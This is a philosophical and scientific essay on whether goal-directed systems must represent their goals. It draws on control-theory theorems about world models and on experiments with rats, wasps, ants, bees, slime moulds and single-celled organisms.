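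William Ramsey argued in *Representation Reconsidered* (2007) that anyone who calls an internal state a representation must explain how it functions as one within the system it belongs to. He called this the job-description challenge. A state that responds to one thing and causes another may act only as a relay. Built-in dispositions don't meet the challenge either, since every mechanism has dispositions. Ramsey thought that the parts of an internal map or model could meet it, because a system can use the relations among those parts in place of relations in the world.

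### The thermostat's dial

The dial of a mechanical thermostat meets some of these conditions. If someone sets it to 20 degrees and the boiler fails, the room may stay at 14, and the setting goes unfulfilled. The setting also persists while the room is cold. But the contact behind the dial can only touch the metal strip or not. The thermostat cannot use the setting to estimate how long the heating will take or to weigh warmth against the price of gas.

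It is harder to say whether the setting works because of what it stands for. Suppose the dial is badly calibrated, so the room settles at 18 degrees when the pointer is at 20. The occupant will say the dial is wrong, and it has misled her about the position of the contact. But the contact is not wrong about anything, because its position makes the room settle at 18 and no other part of the mechanism fixes 20 as the correct temperature. The numeral represents a temperature to the occupant, while the contact affects the circuit only through its position.

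Bechtel, who argued that Watt's governor contains representations, could reply that the circuit uses the contact's position. A follower of Dretske could add that the designers gave that position the function of setting the temperature. These replies may justify calling the contact a representation in a weak sense, but they do not meet Ramsey's challenge, because an engineer can explain everything the contact does by describing when the strip touches it.

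A digital thermostat is a better candidate, since it compares a measurement with a stored number, which is an internal token of the kind Fodor demanded. Yet few people would say that it has a desire the mechanical thermostat lacks. If it doesn't, such a token may be necessary for a desire but is not enough. Cummins's requirements for belief suggest what is missing, because the thermostat uses the stored number in only one comparison and not as a premise for anything else.

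### The magnet in a bacterium

Some marine bacteria, which can survive only where there is no oxygen, contain small magnets called magnetosomes. The earth's magnetic field turns the magnets, and the cell turns with them. In the northern hemisphere the field slopes downward toward the north, so bacteria there that swim toward magnetic north also swim down, away from the oxygen near the surface. Southern bacteria point the other way. Schlicht (2018), in *Does Separating Intentionality From Mental Representation Imply Radical Enactivism?*, recounts Dretske's example of a southern bacterium in northern waters, where its magnets would lead it up toward the oxygen, which would kill it. Dretske considered this a plausible case of misrepresentation.

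Whether the moved bacterium is in error depends on what its magnet stands for. There is no error if the magnet stands for the direction of magnetic south, because the cell swims south, but the magnet is wrong if it stands for the direction of oxygen-free water. In a passage that Chandler quotes, the philosopher Ruth Millikan proposes that a sign stands for the feature to which it adapts its users, the one without which they are guaranteed to fail. The bacterium needs oxygen-free water, not magnetic south as such, so on this view the magnet is wrong. But it is not obvious that the magnet has a user, because it turns the whole cell directly and sends no signal to a steering system.

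The magnet meets the other conditions less well. It gives the cell no direction when there is no magnetic field, and the cell can use it only to line up. The connection between magnetic direction and oxygen probably explains why bacteria with magnets survived, and therefore why this one has a magnet, but the magnetic force alone explains how the bacterium turns now.

Dretske also discussed a rat that has learned to press a lever for food when a red light flashes. Learning during the rat's own lifetime connected its inner response to the light with pressing the lever, because the light went with food. What the inner state indicates therefore helps explain why it now makes that particular rat press. Even here, Dretske found no separate token for the belief that pressing the lever at the flash brings food, and he treated that belief as tacit.

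If the magnet represents the way to oxygen-free water, it is still unclear whether it represents a fact or a goal. Millikan argued that some simple signs represent both at once. She called them pushmi-pullyu representations, after the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories. When a hen finds food and calls her chicks, the call both indicates that food is there and brings the chicks to eat it. The chicks don't need to first learn a fact and then combine it with a desire. If the magnet is a sign at all, it is a pushmi-pullyu representation that directs the cell's present heading, and nothing in it separately represents the goal of being in oxygen-free water.

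An animal that can use the same fact in different ways, for instance by eating food when hungry and ignoring it when full, has begun to separate representing how things are from representing what to do. Experimenters test for this separation by making a reward unattractive and seeing whether the animal still works for it.

Schlicht avoids the dispute over the magnet's content by denying that directedness requires representation, although philosophers have usually treated the two as equivalent. He assigns directedness to whole organisms and representation to mechanisms inside some of them. A cell must take in matter and energy to maintain itself, and things around it count as food only in relation to that need. Schlicht thinks this is enough for the cell to be directed at parts of its surroundings. The magnet's effect is rigid, so he sees no reason to say that the magnet represents anything.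 Organisms with representational mechanisms can also be directed at things that do not exist, such as centaurs.

The proposal works well for the bacterium and the explorer, but the salmon whose home stream has dried up is an awkward case. If the salmon is directed at a stream that no longer exists, then on Schlicht's view it must have a representation, however simple its method of search. If it is directed only at the cues it follows, returning to the stream was never its goal. The moved bacterium is less of a problem. Schlicht could say that the cell's needs determine what it is directed at, even when its magnet leads it the wrong way, so the magnet would not be misrepresenting anything.

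### Does good control require a model?

Several mathematical theorems appear to show that anything that controls its surroundings well must contain a model of them. The best known is the good regulator theorem, from Conant and Ashby's *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (1970). In their set-up, a regulator gives some response to each state of a system, and the response and the state together determine an outcome. The best regulators make the outcome as predictable as possible by minimising its entropy. Conant and Ashby proved that the simplest of these regulators always gives the same response to the same state. They called such a regulator a model of the system because its responses correspond to the system's states.

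This is a weaker claim than the one in their title. Suppose a regulator tosses a coin to decide which of two identical heaters to use in a room. It controls the temperature as well as any other regulator, but the theorem does not cover it because the coin is an unnecessary complication. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, note that Conant and Ashby therefore showed only that some good regulators are models. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, object that the theorem would also count a regulator as a model if it gave the same response in every state, even though nobody could infer the system's state from its responses.

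The theorem also leaves out the goal. Entropy measures how varied the outcomes are, not how desirable they are. By that measure, a regulator that kept a living room at a steady 45 degrees would do as well as one that kept it at 20.

Control theory has a more informative result, the internal model principle. Francis and Wonham (1975), in *The internal model principle for linear multivariable regulators*, studied linear controllers, in which effects are proportional to causes. They proved that such a controller needs feedback from the variable it regulates to keep regulating properly after small changes in the system's parameters. It also needs, inside the feedback loop, a model of the process that generates the disturbances it must cancel and the signals it must follow. Wonham (2018), in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*, informally describes this as a model of the controller's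 "outside world".

The model can be very simple. A controller can exactly cancel a constant loss of heat with an integrator, the component that supplies integral feedback, because reproducing a constant signal only requires holding a constant value. If a disturbance rises and falls regularly, like waves against a ship, the controller needs a component that oscillates at the same frequency.

Methylation is the integrator in *E. coli*, and the cell would need a second integrator to adapt fully to a level of attractant that keeps rising. If methylation is a model of anything, it is a model of a constant signal rather than of food.

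Mathematicians have extended the principle beyond linear systems, but at the price of strong assumptions. Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, identify four in a version by Hepburn and Wonham:

- The environment runs by itself, and the controller cannot influence it.
- Wherever the whole system starts, it eventually enters the target states and stays there.
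- Within the target states, the controller runs without depending on further input.
- Once the system has settled, each state of the environment occurs with exactly one state of the whole system, including the controller.

A street lamp that sets its clock by the sun and then relies on the clock roughly meets these conditions, and in this sense its clock is a model of the day. Each time of day corresponds to one position of the clock, and the clock advances by itself. Moving the old position on by an hour gives the same result as waiting an hour and finding the position that corresponds to the new time.

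The principle in this form does not apply to many ordinary feedback devices. A household thermostat does not meet the conditions, because it must keep responding to the temperature even when the room is comfortable. Baltieri and colleagues say the same of any controller that corrects errors caused by noise and allows some margin around its target. They also find the last of the four assumptions hard to justify.

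### Models that an observer can ascribe

Virgo and colleagues do without these assumptions by changing what it means to have a model. An observer first chooses a set G of joint states of the agent and its environment that count as success. The agent is a good regulator if G contains some non-empty set R of joint states that the pair never leaves once it is there. For each state x of the agent, let

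ψ(x) = all environment states y such that (x, y) is in R

The observer can then interpret an agent in state x as believing that the environment is in one of the states in ψ(x).

A simplified thermostat, for example, has two states, on and off. The room warms by one degree at each step while the heating is on and cools by one degree while it is off. The thermostat switches on when the temperature falls to 19, switches off when it rises to 21, and otherwise stays as it is. Starting from (on, 19), the pair of thermostat state and temperature moves to (on, 20), (off, 21), (off, 20) and back to (on, 19). These four joint states make up R. So ψ(on) = {19, 20} and ψ(off) = {20, 21}, and an observer can say that when the thermostat is on, it believes the room is at 19 or 20 degrees.

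The supposed belief also changes as a belief should. If the room is at 19 or 20 degrees and the heating is on, the temperature at the next step must be 20 or 21. If it is 21, the thermostat switches off, and 21 is in ψ(off). The general proof works the same way. If y is in ψ(x), then (x, y) is in R. The next joint state must also be in R, so the environment's new state is in ψ of the agent's new state.

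Every good regulator can therefore be interpreted as having a model, but the model may be trivial. Virgo and colleagues point out that their theorem covers a doorstop. A doorstop has only one state, so the belief an observer ascribes to it never changes. A detective's beliefs change with each clue, and in that case the interpretation probably captures something the detective really knows.

### What general agents must contain

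Richens and colleagues reach a stronger conclusion by requiring much more of the agent. Its environment has finitely many states, all visible to the agent and all reachable from one another, and fixed probabilities determine what each action leads to. The agent receives a goal, which may be a long sequence of steps or a choice between sequences. For every goal of up to n steps, it must succeed almost as often as the best possible agent. Richens and colleagues prove that one can work out the probabilities that govern the environment from such an agent's choices.

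An observer can estimate how likely an action is to work from the agent's choices between incompatible goals. Suppose the action works 70% of the time and the agent will try it ten times. The agent can aim either for more than r successes or for at most r. An ideal agent aims for more than r when r is 6 or less, and for at most r when r is 7 or more. From where this switch occurs, the observer can infer that the probability is about 0.7.

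For a true probability P, the error of the inferred value is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

where δ is the largest fraction by which the agent's success rate falls short of the best possible. If P is 0.5 and δ is zero, the error is at most 0.1 for n = 51 and at most 0.01 for n = 5,001. An agent that can manage longer goals must therefore contain more accurate information about its environment.

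Richens and colleagues tested the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, a case the theorem does not cover. The recovered probabilities were still fairly accurate on average, and they improved as the agents learned to achieve longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to less general agents and to environments that the agent can only partly observe.

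The result does not hold for agents that choose actions only for their immediate outcome. Such an agent has to pick the action most likely to succeed, but it doesn't need an estimate of how likely that is. Richens and colleagues proved that its choices put no useful limits on the probabilities. Thermostats and bacteria are more like these agents than the general ones, because they respond to present or recent conditions and nobody can give them a new sequence of goals.

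### Why a world model is not a goal

Even if every capable agent contains a model of its world, it might not represent its goal. A postman and a burglar can use the same street map, so the map alone does not determine what its user is trying to do. An agent can also represent a goal without having a good model, as an explorer does when he searches for El Dorado with a map that is badly wrong about it.

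In each of these newer theorems, the goal comes from outside the mathematics of the model. Baltieri and colleagues include the target states in the definition of the control problem, while Virgo and colleagues let the observer choose G. For example, the two-state thermostat keeps the room between 19 and 21 degrees, and therefore also between 15 and 30. An observer could name either range as its goal and use the same R, and so ascribe exactly the same beliefs, because nothing in the thermostat determines which goal is right.

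Richens and colleagues compare their method with planning and inverse reinforcement learning. Planning uses a world model and a goal to find a policy, a rule for choosing actions. Inverse reinforcement learning uses a policy and a world model to find a goal, and their own method uses a policy and its goals to find a world model. Each method needs two of the three to find the third, so a world model alone does not determine a goal.

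They also warn that their theorem does not show that an agent uses the model its policy contains, for example to plan. An outsider may have to ask the agent a great many questions to extract the model. In that case, the model may be no more explicit than the location of Cummins's house is in his directions. It would be implicit in what the agent would do, but no particular part of the agent would encode it.

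The agents in the theorem have one good candidate for a goal representation, the goal they receive as an input. It can go unfulfilled, it is present before the end state exists, and changing it alters what the agent does in many situations. But the theorem assumes this input and does not prove that a successful agent must have one. An agent built for a single goal doesn't need it, because its designers can arrange its parts to serve that goal, as the calculator's designers did for sums.

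## Experiments that separate goal-guided action from habit and reflex

A rat that presses a lever for food may do so because an internal state represents the food. Or the sight of the lever might trigger the pressing directly, as cold triggers a thermostat. Both mechanisms produce the same behaviour while the lever works and the rat is hungry, so experimenters have to change something that would affect only one of them.

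Experimenters can change the outcome's value, for example by making the food sickening, and see whether the animal still works for it. They can also block the usual route to the outcome and see whether the animal finds another. Psychologists often reserve "goal-directed" for behaviour that passes such tests, and *The why, what, where, when and how of goal-directed choice* makes an internal representation of the desired outcome part of the definition. "Goal-guided" is a clearer name for this narrower class, since a thermostat's behaviour is goal-directed in the broad sense.

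### Making the food worthless

For much of the twentieth century, the leading theories of how animals learn from rewards gave the goal no role. Edward Thorndike's Law of Effect (1911) held that a reward strengthens the connection between a stimulus and the response the animal has just made to it. On this view, food strengthens the connection between the sight of a lever and pressing it, and afterwards a rat needs no information about food to press. Edward Tolman, by contrast, argued in 1932 that animals learn what their actions lead to. According to *Behavioural and Neurochemical Analysis of Stimulus-Response Habits in Rats* (Nelson, 2006), the dispute made little progress for decades because nobody had an experiment that could settle it.

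Outcome devaluation tests whether an animal acts for a goal or from habit. A hungry rat first learns to press a lever for food. Later it eats the same food without pressing for it, then gets an injection of lithium chloride, which makes it ill. The rat now avoids the food. It then gets the lever back, but pressing no longer delivers anything. If the rat presses because it expects the food, it should press less than a rat that still likes the food. If the lever simply triggers pressing, the illness should make no difference, because pressing never led to it.

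The experimenter withholds food in this last stage because, if each press produced the sickening food, even a rat with no expectations would soon learn to stop. In a separate reacquisition test, the experimenter brings the food back to check that the rat has acquired an aversion.

A 1980 experiment by Christopher Adams seemed to favour Thorndike. Rats with an aversion to sucrose pellets pressed the lever as much as other rats when no pellets came, and pressed less only when the pellets returned. Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, got a different result after briefer training. Their rats earned one food by pressing and received another free, whatever they did. The two foods came on separate days in one experiment and alternated within each session in another. Half the rats then acquired an aversion to the earned food, and the other half,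 the control group, acquired one to the free food. When tested without food, the first group pressed less. Reacquisition tests confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong.

The control group makes this result convincing. Every rat had been ill and had come to dislike a food it knew from the experiment, so neither sickness nor a general distaste for the box can explain the difference. The difference depended on which food the lever had produced. The rats must have stored something about that food and its link with the lever, and the food's current value to them affected how much they pressed. Because bacteria also succeed reliably, this result is much better evidence of a goal representation than reliable success is.

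It doesn't show what kind of link the rats had stored. Perhaps the lever merely reminded them of the food, which disgusted them, so they avoided the lever. In that case, they would have associated the lever with food without learning that pressing it produces food.

### How long training produces a habit

Adams suspected that his 1980 rats had practised too much. In *Variations in the Sensitivity of Instrumental Responding to Reinforcer Devaluation* (1982), he let some rats earn 100 rewards and others 500, one for each press. Illness then gave half of each group an aversion to the food. According to Nelson, the aversion reduced pressing in the rats that had earned 100 rewards, but those that had earned 500 pressed about as much as rats that still liked the food. When the food returned, all the rats with an aversion pressed less, so the illness had worked even after the longer training. That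 training had turned pressing into a habit, a learned response that the situation triggers regardless of the outcome's current value.

The rats with more training had both pressed more and eaten more, so Adams tried to separate the two. Another set of rats had to press nine times on average for each reward after the first 50 rewards, so they made about 500 presses but earned only 100 rewards. Those trained over two days remained sensitive to devaluation, while those trained over ten days did not. Repetition alone is therefore not enough to form a habit.

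In another experiment, Adams gave one group of rats nine sessions of free food with the levers withdrawn, then had them make 500 presses for 50 rewards. These rats had earned no more food than a lightly trained group that was still sensitive to devaluation, but they had eaten as much as a heavily trained group. They were as insensitive to devaluation as the heavily trained rats, which suggests that long experience of the food contributes to habits.

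The rule linking presses to food also matters. On a ratio schedule, each press has some chance of producing food, so a rat that presses twice as fast gets about twice as much. On an interval schedule, the next reward becomes available only after some time has passed, and presses before then produce nothing, so pressing faster brings little extra food.

Dickinson, Nicholas and Adams (1983) compared ratio and interval schedules in *The Effect of the Instrumental Training Contingency on Susceptibility to Reinforcer Devaluation*. After initial practice, their rats earned 30 rewards in each of two sessions. One group worked on a ratio schedule and another on an interval schedule. A third group had a ratio schedule on which each press was as likely to earn a reward as in the interval group, and a fourth had an interval schedule that matched the first group's times between rewards. Rats with an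 aversion to the reward pressed less than rats without one in both ratio groups, but not in either interval group. Neither the chance that a press would earn a reward nor the time between rewards can therefore explain the difference.

*Actions and Habits* (2018) proposes that what a rat learns about its action depends on the correlation it experiences between how fast it acts and how often the outcome comes. This correlation is strong on ratio schedules and weak on interval schedules. It can also fade with practice, because a rat that presses at a steady rate rarely finds out what happens when it presses less. Nelson's results fit this explanation. Rats formed habits as their pressing rates became stable, but changing the schedule or the size of the reward disrupted the routine and made them sensitive to the food's value again, even after extended training.

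Experiments on the brain show that the overtrained rat still knows about the food. Yin, Knowlton and Balleine found in 2004 that damage to the outer part of the dorsal striatum, a structure deep in the forebrain, prevented habits from forming. In 2003, Coutureau and Killcross let a habit form and then temporarily inactivated the infralimbic cortex, a small region at the front of the brain. The rats became sensitive to devaluation again, so they had kept information about the outcome even when it did not guide their pressing. A failed devaluation test is therefore evidence about what controls a particular behaviour, and the animal may still represent the outcome and use that representation for something else.

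### A belief and a desire

The psychologists Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson proposed in 1990 that an animal's action should be explained by beliefs and desires only if it meets two criteria. The desire criterion requires that the animal act because it wants the outcome. Devaluation tests this, since an animal should stop working for something it no longer wants. The belief criterion requires that the animal act because it believes the action produces the outcome. To test this, an experimenter has to change whether the action produces it.

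An omission schedule reverses the usual arrangement, so that food comes only if the animal refrains from acting. In 1998, Dickinson and colleagues let rats press two levers for food pellets, then added a sugar solution that came at random times. Pressing one of the levers delayed the solution. Rats that had earned 120 pellets on each lever cut down on pressing the lever that caused the delay, but rats that had earned 360 pressed both levers alike. A general attraction to levers could not explain this, so the rats with less training must have been sensitive to the effects of pressing a particular lever. After more training, pressing no longer showed this sensitivity, and it had also failed the test of desire.

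Some behaviour that looks purposeful fails from the start. Heyes and Dickinson (1995), in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, describe a pigeon that had learned that a small visual signal meant food and pecked at it. The experimenters then cancelled the food whenever the pigeon pecked. The signal stopped predicting food, and the pecking died out over several trials. The food then returned, so the signal predicted food again and the pigeon went back to pecking. It completed two cycles in 40 trials.

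The philosopher Colin Allen and the biologist Marc Bekoff had objected that an animal might keep a false belief on such a schedule if its action still seemed to succeed now and then. This makes the pigeon's behaviour hard to explain, because getting food by not pecking led it to resume pecking, which prevented it from getting food. The pigeon may well have expected food when it saw the signal, but that does not show that it pecked in order to get food.

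A failed test is harder to interpret than a passed one. Heyes and Dickinson give the example of rats that learn to work for a sugar solution while hungry and are then made thirsty. The change affects how hard they work for the solution only if they have previously drunk it while thirsty, because rats have to learn that it is good for thirst. A researcher who did not know this would wrongly conclude that rats without that experience had no desire for the solution.

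Allen and Bekoff also thought that researchers should pay more attention to an animal's evolutionary history and natural surroundings. Heyes and Dickinson replied that natural selection makes even unthinking behaviour look rational in the conditions in which it evolved, so experimenters must test it where the usual connections no longer hold. The argument is sound, and it also applies to the magnetic bacteria that swim toward oxygen in the wrong hemisphere. But Heyes and Dickinson's criteria suit animals that can learn a new action for a reward. A creature that can't might still represent a goal that guides its inborn behaviour, and the lever tests would not detect it. *GOALIATH*, a theory of goal-directed behaviour, suggests that even these two criteria may involve more theory than necessary.

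### A stored value and a recomputed one

Reinforcement learning, the mathematical study of learning from reward, makes the contrast between habit and goal-guided action precise. A model-free learner stores one number for each action, recording how well that action has turned out. A model-based learner stores a model of what each action leads to and calculates the action's value from what those outcomes are worth now.

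Suppose that food is worth 1 and that every press delivers it. The model-free learner starts with a value V of 0 for pressing. After each press it moves V a fraction α of the way toward the reward r that it has just received:

V ← V + α(r − V)

If α is 0.1, V reaches 0.65 after ten presses and 0.995, or about 1, after fifty. The experimenter then makes the food aversive, with a value of −1, while the learner is away from the lever. Because the learner isn't pressing, it doesn't apply the rule, and V stays at about 1. V contains no information about what the reward was, so a change in the food's value can't change V directly.

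The model-based learner computes

V(press) = P(food | press) × U(food)

where P is the probability that a press brings food and U is what food is now worth. Before devaluation this gives 1 × 1 = 1, and afterwards 1 × (−1) = −1. If doing nothing is worth 0, the learner should stop pressing at once, although it has never pressed the lever and got bad food.

The same rule explains why the test needs a control group and why the food must be withheld. With no food, r is 0, and ten presses lower the model-free learner's V from 1 to 0.35, whether or not the food has become aversive. A decline in pressing alone therefore does not show sensitivity to the outcome. If the aversive food returns, each press gives r = −1, and V falls below 0 at the seventh press. A purely habitual rat would then also stop pressing, as Adams's overtrained rats began to do when their food came back.

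*Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* simulates the experiment with these values for food. The simulated rat gets food only if it presses the lever and then goes to the food tray. Recomputing values is more accurate than looking up stored ones, but slower. With extended training in an unchanging box, the extra accuracy is rarely worth the delay, so the simulated rat comes to rely on stored values. Real rats seldom switch cleanly from one method to the other. *Actions and Habits* holds that both systems run in parallel and their effects add up, which would explain why a rat that is sensitive to devaluation usually keeps pressing a little.

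The model-based learner stores facts about the world separately from how much an outcome is worth. The hen's call to her chicks, the bacterium's magnet and the model-free learner's single number all lack this separation. But a learner needs only a small part of a model to pass a devaluation test. It could store "pressing gives food" and nothing about other ways to get food. It would still arrive at −1, but it couldn't work out where else to go if the lever broke.

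### Do people form habits in the laboratory?

Experimenters have found it surprisingly difficult to produce habits in people, even though people seem to act from habit in everyday life, as when they drive toward work on a day off. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* reports five failed attempts to produce habits by overtraining.

In the first experiment, people pressed one of two foot pedals to avoid a shock to the left or right wrist. A white square on a screen showed which shock was coming. One group of 36 practised responding to each signal twice, and another group of 38 practised 33 times. The experimenters then unplugged the electrode from one wrist while the participant watched, so one pedal no longer served any purpose, and presented the squares again. Other versions used unpleasant noise, points or food, with up to 160 practice trials for each signal spread over three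 days. Longer training did not make people less sensitive to the change in the outcome.

A joint study by four laboratories, *Determining the Effects of Training Duration on the Behavioral Expression of Habitual Control in Humans* (Pool and colleagues, 2022), found no overall effect of the amount of training on habitual behaviour. An exploratory analysis suggested that people with little emotional stress did become more habitual with practice, while stressed people were habitual from early on. Because this pattern was found by searching the data afterwards, it needs a fresh test before anyone relies on it.

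People may form habits in these experiments and then override them. Hardwick and colleagues (2019) tested this idea in *Time-Dependent Competition between Goal-Directed and Habitual Response Preparation*. Participants practised matching symbols to keys for four days, then the experimenters changed some of the pairings. Participants learned the new pairings easily, but they often pressed the old key when they had to answer within roughly a third to two thirds of a second. With a little more time they pressed the correct key. Their knowledge of the task hid the habit when they had enough time, whereas the overtrained rats acted out of habit even though they knew the outcome.

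Overtraining does not always produce habits in rats either. *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats* trained rats on a ratio schedule to press a lever for alcohol. Even after at least 100 sessions, they pressed less right after free access to alcohol than right after free access to sugar solution. Some rats became more sensitive to this prior access over time, and others less. Ruth Colwill and Robert Rescorla had earlier found lasting sensitivity in rats trained with more than one response and more than one reward. According to Nelson, Dickinson and colleagues suggested that having several options keeps the connection between acting and being rewarded noticeable.

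Experiments can still distinguish habit from goal-guided action under some conditions, but these findings show that practice does not inevitably turn goal-guided action into habit. Experimenters identify a habit by finding that devaluing the outcome has no effect on the behaviour. An animal or a person might show no effect for other reasons, such as inattention or a weak aversion, so a null result is persuasive only alongside a check like the reacquisition test.

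### The wasp at its burrow

Devaluation tests whether an animal's behaviour depends on the value of its outcome. The other kind of experiment keeps that value the same and interferes with how the animal reaches the outcome. The best-known case concerns a digger wasp of the genus *Sphex*, which stocks its burrow with paralysed crickets for its young to eat.

The wasp drags a cricket to the entrance of its burrow, goes in to inspect, then comes out and pulls the cricket inside. If someone moves the cricket a few centimetres away during the inspection, the wasp brings it back to the entrance and inspects the burrow again. The French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre, who tried this in the nineteenth century, reported moving one wasp's cricket forty times, with the same response each time. Dean Wooldridge retold the story in a popular book of 1963, and Dennett and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter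 made it a standard illustration of mindless behaviour that looks intelligent.

In *The Sphex Story* (2013), the philosopher Fred Keijzer traced the anecdote to its origins and found that it leaves out much of what Fabre saw. At another colony Fabre studied, the wasps gave up the routine after two or three interruptions and dragged the cricket straight in. Later observers also got mixed results, and none established the endless repetition that made the story famous.

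Fabre's variable results refute the claim that the wasp's whole sequence is a fixed chain of reflexes, but they are not clear evidence that the wasp represents a goal. The wasps that stopped inspecting the burrow skipped a step that was doing no good, as an animal trying to get its cricket underground would. But the tendency to inspect may simply weaken when the same thing happens several times in quick succession. To choose between these explanations, an experimenter would have to vary something that matters only to the goal, such as whether the burrow is still fit to use. Even a wasp that repeated the inspection forty times would not clearly lack a goal representation, because a second look at the burrow might be sensible when something has just moved its prey.

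### Ants on stilts

The displaced ants carried some record of where the nest lay, but moving them did not reveal how an ant measures distance. Dhein's *How Ants Can Help Solve the Mystery of Intentionality* lists three proposals: insects might track the energy they spend, how fast the ground and surrounding objects move across their field of vision, or their own leg movements.

Matthias Wittlinger, Rüdiger Wehner and Harald Wolf tested the last proposal in *The Ant Odometer* (2006). Desert ants walked 10 metres along a channel from their nest to a feeder. The experimenters caught them there, lengthened some ants' legs with glued-on pig-bristle stilts, and shortened others' legs to stumps. They then put the ants in a parallel channel with no nest and noted where each ant stopped running and began to search back and forth. Ants with normal legs began searching at about 10 metres, ants on stilts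 at about 15, and ants on stumps at just under 6.

This is what we would expect if ants count strides or do something equivalent. An ant that takes 1,000 strides of one centimetre on the way out travels 10 metres. If stilts then lengthen its stride to 1.5 centimetres, 1,000 strides will take it 15 metres on the way back. Ants that later made the whole journey on their altered legs searched at about the right distance again, because their strides were the same length in both directions. So the stilts had changed how far each stride took the ants without damaging their ability to judge distance.

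The experiment is unusually good evidence of a representation because the hypothesis that the ant has one predicts the size and direction of its error. Dhein adds that when ant researchers say an insect has information about distance, they expect the connection between its internal state and distance to hold in many environments. A stride counter meets this requirement because an ant takes strides wherever it walks. Dhein thinks such expectations shape research more than the philosophical view that a state's meaning comes from its evolutionary history.

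The record might still not represent the nest as a goal. It may be a running total that grows on the way out and shrinks on the way back, and the ant may be built to start searching when the total reaches zero. The ant would then need no further state that represents the nest as the place to be. The record would both represent the remaining distance and make the ant run it, like one of Millikan's pushmi-pullyu representations.

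### Do honeybees have a map?

An animal with a map could use its information about places more freely, for instance by taking a new short cut when something blocks its usual way. Tolman proposed in 1948 that rats have a cognitive map, an internal representation of their surroundings that works like a map. Researchers on mammals now widely accept the idea, but researchers on insects are divided. *The cognitive map debate in insects* (Dhein, 2023) traces the disagreement to Wehner and Randolf Menzel, who trained under the same mentor. In 1990, they jointly concluded that neither ants nor bees have cognitive maps. Menzel later came to believe that honeybees have them, while Wehner went on developing explanations that don't involve them.

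The two sides largely agree on what a map would be. Menzel's side holds that a bee combines what it remembers into a single representation, which it can consult when deciding where to go. Wehner's side holds that separate processes, such as path integration and memory for familiar views, each indicate a direction. On this view, the nervous system weights and combines these directions to set a course, and the insect never works out where it is.

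An experiment with honeybees shows how hard it is to tell whether an animal is using a mental map or steering by familiar views. In 2014, Cheeseman, Menzel and colleagues anaesthetised bees for several hours, which delayed their internal clocks and made them misread direction from the sun. After release at a new site, the bees first flew the wrong way, then corrected their course and returned to the hive. Cheeseman and colleagues argued that bees without a map would have remained misled by the sun. Cheung and colleagues replied the same year that the bees could have steered by familiar views of the landscape.

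Dhein thinks that the debate continues because the two groups have different aims and methods and favour different animals. Menzel's approach owes more to American theories of learning, and Wehner's to the European study of instinct. The dispute also affects Michael Rescorla's argument, against Millikan, that honeybees keep information about the world separate from motivation. Dhein points out that Rescorla relied mainly on research by Menzel's side, which believes that bees have maps. Models from Wehner's side do not clearly separate information from motivation. Even if bees do have maps, a map would not determine a bee's goal.

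### Mazes and learning without a brain

The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* can also solve some route-finding problems, although it has no nervous system. In its feeding stage it is one enormous cell with millions of nuclei, and it spreads over surfaces as a network of tubes. *Thoughts from the forest floor* (Reid, 2023) describes an experiment in which Toshiyuki Nakagaki and colleagues let slime mould fill a labyrinth that had food at two points. The organism withdrew from the dead ends and longer passages until one tube remained, along the shortest path between the food sources.

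The slime mould's route emerges from local events. Each small region of the cell expands and contracts rhythmically, and faster near food, which pumps fluid through the network. Tubes that carry more fluid grow thicker and the others wither, and a short path between two food sources carries the most. The shortest path can therefore survive without anything representing it or the whole maze. In another kind of maze, food at the centre releases chemicals that spread along the channels, so the slime mould only has to follow them. Reid notes that the labyrinth experiments test navigation and not learning, because no individual faces the same maze twice.

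A U-shaped barrier comes closer to blocking the usual route. Sugar spreads from beyond the barrier, and a slime mould that heads straight for it ends up in the trap. To get out, it has to move away from the sugar for a while. It can do this because it leaves a trail of slime and tends to avoid places that already have slime on them. When Reid and colleagues covered the whole surface with slime beforehand, so that the organism's own trail no longer stood out, far fewer slime moulds escaped. The trail serves as a memory outside the body of where the organism has been, but it doesn't record where the food is or that the food is worth reaching.

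Slime moulds can also learn by habituation, the fading of a response to a repeated, harmless stimulus. In *Habituation in Non-Neural Organisms*, Boisseau, Vogel and Dussutour (2016) made slime moulds cross a bridge containing quinine or caffeine, which they normally avoid, to reach food. Over several days the moulds came to cross without hesitating, but after a break from the substance they avoided it again.

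The trumpet-shaped *Stentor*, a single-celled pond organism that attaches itself to surfaces, shows both flexible behaviour and habituation. Dexter, Prabakaran and Gunawardena (2019), in *A Complex Hierarchy of Avoidance Behaviors in a Single-Cell Eukaryote*, squirted tiny plastic beads at individual cells. A cell might bend away or reverse the beating of the hairs around its mouth. If the beads kept coming, it might contract, and eventually it might let go and swim off. Cells varied a good deal, but the milder responses tended to come first. After a contraction, whether a cell contracted again or let go seemed random, with equal odds. This behaviour is persistent and flexible, but the continuing irritation is enough to keep the cell going, so it doesn't need to represent the goal of being free of the irritation.

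Rajan and colleagues (2023) studied habituation with an automatic tapping device in *Single-Cell Analysis of Habituation in Stentor coeruleus*. A tap makes a Stentor cell contract. After many taps of the same strength it stops responding, but it still contracts when the tap is harder. Individual cells switched abruptly from being likely to contract to being unlikely to, and a two-state model described their behaviour well. Because the cells switched at different times, the decline looks gradual when averaged over many of them.

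The result is good evidence of learning in a single cell, but it concerns the cell's response to a stimulus. *Stentor* does not have to learn that contracting has any effect, so there is no learned outcome for an experimenter to devalue. A comparable test would train a cell to do something for a reward, such as swimming to one side for food, then devalue the food alone and measure whether the cell swam to that side less.

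## Whether knowledge-how is a kind of knowledge-that

A rat that stops pressing a lever once its food turns bad seems to have stored something like the fact that pressing brings food. If so, perhaps knowing how to get food is just knowing such a fact. Intellectualists hold that all knowledge-how is knowledge of facts. Philosophers have debated this view mainly with human examples, since nobody doubts that people know facts.

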